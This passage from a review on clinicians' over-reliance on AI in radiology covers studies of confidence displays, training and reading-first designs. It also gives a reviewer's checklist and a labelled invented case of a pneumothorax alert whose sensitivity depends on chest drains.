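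The researchers chose the AI's mistakes so that the figure for similar people was suitably low for half of them and misleadingly high for the other half. When the figure was low, participants had 45% lower odds of following the wrong prediction than those who saw the prediction alone. When it was high, their odds were 88% higher. This does not fit Gurney and colleagues' claim that the information was especially valuable when the AI was "wrong but confident". People who saw the figure followed such mistakes slightly less often than people who saw a confidence score, but the difference was not significant.

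*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports a similar limit in a puzzle task. When the AI was wrong, participants who saw its predicted probability recovered the right answer 37.5% of the time, compared with 16.2% for those who saw an explanation from a language model. There was no statistical evidence that adding heatmaps, explanations or probabilities raised accuracy compared with showing the prediction alone.

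A hospital could reasonably display local performance for similar patients, but someone has to choose what "similar" means. An overall performance figure for all chest radiographs from the emergency department would mislead a doctor if the tool did much worse on films taken at the bedside.

### Training and reading first

According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, two thirds of the clinicians in the Michigan trial did not know that AI could be systematically biased by patients' demographics. But there is little evidence that a course on the limits of heatmaps would make clinicians better at rejecting wrong advice. The closest test so far is Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues' experiment, in which videos had no significant effect on radiologists' errors.

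Proposals for training clinicians are more developed than the evidence for them. *Do as AI say* suggests that new users work through a library of cases chosen to show the system's strengths and weaknesses, but says the form this should take is an open research question. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* recommends simulations with deliberately wrong AI advice. Such practice seems more promising than a lecture because trainees find out whether they were fooled. A hospital could test it by randomly assigning half of its residents to the exercise and later comparing how often the two groups accept errors on new films.

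*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a small simulation with 20 residents, found a strong protective effect of a higher level of training (odds ratio 0.09). However, "training" here means seniority in radiology, and the residents read written descriptions instead of images, so the result is little evidence about whether a course on AI would help.

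Pesapane lists nine skills for residents, including asking which patients and scanners supplied the training data, distinguishing a score from a probability and explaining the software's role to patients. He wants radiologists to treat a saliency map as a prompt to look again, never as reassurance. He also wants them to notice when they start reading faster, although he says people can't see automation bias in themselves. Software that records reading times would probably detect the change more reliably than the radiologists would. He judges any course by whether it teaches participants how they would notice the tool failing in their own department before anyone else does.

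His first recommendation is to read the film before opening the AI's output. Psychologists use the term "cognitive forcing" for designs that require this. *AI Watchdog* (2026) summarizes earlier work as showing that, in single decisions, forcing reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations did. But in a study of psychiatric violence-risk decisions with 373 participants, three forcing designs failed to reduce bias, particularly among people less inclined to think hard. In radiology, the Milan readers followed wrong advice almost as often when they saw it after making their own decision as when they saw it before.

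Reading first also has drawbacks. *Improving Clinical Imaging Systems using Cognition based Approaches* (2025) notes that delaying the output reduces the time AI can save. Users may also dislike the delay. *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024) describes earlier research in which users gave the lowest ratings to the forcing designs that reduced over-reliance most. Conti and colleagues (2026) write in *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* that reading first can raise sensitivity but may produce more false positives and take longer, whereas showing the marks from the start can improve sensitivity and specificity and save time.

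In MASAI, a randomized trial of mammography screening, readers with AI support first looked at the images without the software's marks. The AI-supported group detected 244 cancers, compared with 203 in the group with standard double reading, and the reading workload fell by almost half. Reading the images before seeing the marks is therefore workable in a screening programme. But the AI also decided which examinations needed two readers, so we can't attribute the extra cancers detected to the order of reading.

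A department can measure over-reliance if clinicians read the image before seeing the AI's result, whether or not reading first reduces over-reliance. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends recording the clinician's initial decision, the AI's result and the final decision. Suppose the AI's advice leads readers to correct 12 wrong diagnoses and abandon 9 right ones. The number of correct diagnoses rises by three, but overall accuracy alone would hide the nine patients whose diagnosis the advice made worse.

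Another approach is to make the advice easier to check. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the task alone. A mark on a fractured rib meets this condition, unlike a patch over half a lung. *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* (2024) tested a design that retrieves images with a similar label and leaves the comparison to the clinician. The design increased accuracy on chest radiographs, particularly for radiologists who were unsure. However, the Johns Hopkins physicians were poor at resisting wrong advice even when they had a comparison film beside the patient's own.

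### A reviewer's sequence of checks

A reviewer should check a tool's performance first and its maps later, because a tool that performs poorly is unsuitable however good its maps are.

| Check | Evidence to request | What failure looks like |
|---|---|---|
| External validation | Results from hospitals that supplied no training data | All test patients come from the training hospitals, or performance drops sharply elsewhere |
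| Subgroups | Sensitivity and false alarms by scanner, department, severity and existing treatment, with the number of patients | A good average hides poor results in the patients who most need the diagnosis, or nobody recorded the relevant feature |
| Local threshold | Sensitivity and false alarms on the buyer's own films at the threshold it will use | The AUROC holds up but the tool misses most cases or floods the department with alerts |
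| Confidence | How well the score separates right outputs from wrong ones at the new hospital | Wrong outputs have scores as high as right ones |
| Faithfulness | Weight randomization and deletion tests on this network with this heatmap method | The map barely changes with random weights, or removing the marked pixels matters no more than removing random ones |
| Random maps | Maps for randomly drawn errors and successes | The file contains only chosen successes, or maps for errors look just as convincing |
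| Reader study | Results without AI, with the output alone and with the output and map, including wrong outputs | All the advice was right, or readers accepted more errors when they saw the map |
| Interpretable model | Accuracy of a serious interpretable alternative on the same patients | Nobody tried one, or it performed as well as the black box |

Clinicians and reviewers should look at the model's confidence before the heatmap, because confidence is easier to obtain and was the better signal in Chapagai and colleagues' study. A raw confidence score does not fully measure reliability, though. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* describes two ways to estimate uncertainty separately. Developers can run the same image through the network many times, randomly switching off different parts of the network each time, or they can train several networks and compare their answers.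 Wide variation in the answers suggests that the case needs a closer look. The reviewer should ask whether this variation predicts errors at a new hospital, since several networks can give the same wrong answer.

Studies will often omit the faithfulness tests. The same review cites a survey of 490 radiology studies published between 2016 and early 2021. Of these, 179 included some form of explanation, and only one used a formal measure of the explanation's quality.

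For the random maps, a reviewer can arrange a small blinded test. The company supplies 20 correct alerts and 20 false ones with similar scores, in random order. One group of radiologists sorts them into right and wrong using the films and maps, while a comparable group uses only the films. A radiologist who guessed would average 20 correct out of 40 and would get 27 or more only about 2% of the time. Radiologists can recognize some false alerts from the film alone, so the comparison between the groups matters most. If the group with maps does no better than the other, the maps have not helped them find errors, although 40 films are too few to rule out a small benefit.

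### An invented dossier: the pneumothorax alert

In this invented example, a company wants to sell software that alerts emergency doctors to a collapsed lung (pneumothorax). In the company's test, the software found 180 of 200 collapsed lungs (90% sensitivity), and all 180 heatmaps marked the correct side of the chest.

Guessing would pick the correct side half the time, so the maps are less impressive than they look. More importantly, doctors insert a chest drain on the same side as the collapsed lung, so a map that marked only the drain would also be on the correct side. Because Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found that a published model relied on the drain as a shortcut, the reviewer asks for separate results for images with and without a drain.

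| Collapsed lungs | Cases | Found | Missed | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a drain | 160 | 152 | 8 | 95% |
| Without a drain | 40 | 28 | 12 | 70% |
| All | 200 | 180 | 20 | 90% |

Patients without a drain make up a fifth of the cases but 12 of the 20 misses. They are the patients who need the alert, because doctors have already found and treated the others. With only 40 such patients, the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity is wide, about 55% to 82%, but even its upper end is below the advertised 90%. Doctors could not have caught these 12 misses by inspecting a map, because the software displayed no map for them.

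If *d* is the share of collapsed lungs that already have a drain, the overall sensitivity is

$$0.95 \times d + 0.70 \times (1 - d)$$

The company's test had *d* = 0.8, which gives a sensitivity of 90%. For new arrivals in an emergency department, *d* is close to 0, and the same software has a sensitivity of about 70%.

The split does not prove that the network uses the drain, because untreated collapses may be smaller and harder to see. To find out, the company could paint the drains out of the 160 films and run the software again, then repeat the test with similar strips painted out elsewhere instead. If the software found only 115 of the collapses without the drains, but still found 150 after the control edits, the drain would be the likely reason for the split. The company could also test films of patients who have a drain for fluid but no collapsed lung, which a network that relied on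 drains should often flag. Whatever the cause, the hospital has to plan for a sensitivity of 70%.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 emergency films, 20 show an untreated collapse. The software finds 14 of these, misses 6, and raises 26 false alarms, so 14 of its 40 alerts (35%) are correct. Of the 960 films without an alert, 6 show a collapse, so the absence of an alert lowers the risk from 2% to about 0.6%. That is useful, but not enough to stop looking for a collapse.

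The hospital could lower the threshold. If the software then found 18 of the 20 collapses but raised 78 false alarms, only 19% of its alerts would be right, and tired doctors might start to ignore them. The hospital needs its own films to choose a threshold, and the heatmap doesn't help with that choice.

The rest of the file is no stronger. All the patients came from the hospitals that supplied the training data, the company ran no weight randomization or deletion test, and the maps it attached are all from correct alerts. The company reports that doctors' accuracy rose from 80% to 92% in its reader study, but the software was right on every film, so nobody had a chance to follow a mistake. The company should repeat the study with films on which the software misses a collapsed lung or raises a false alarm, and include a group that sees the alert without the map. It should also try a model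 that is easier to check, such as a network that outlines the air around the lung and bases its alert on the width of the gap, which a radiologist could measure on the film.

A reviewer should not accept this file as support for an emergency alert. It supports the much less useful claim that the software finds most collapsed lungs that doctors have already drained. To estimate a sensitivity near 70% to within 5 percentage points, the company would need about 320 patients with untreated collapses, preferably from several new hospitals.

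If a hospital already owns the software, its doctors need a shorter version beside the screen: "This software misses about 3 in 10 collapsed lungs that have no drain. A lung may be collapsed even if there is no alert. The heatmap shows where the score came from but doesn't show whether it is right."
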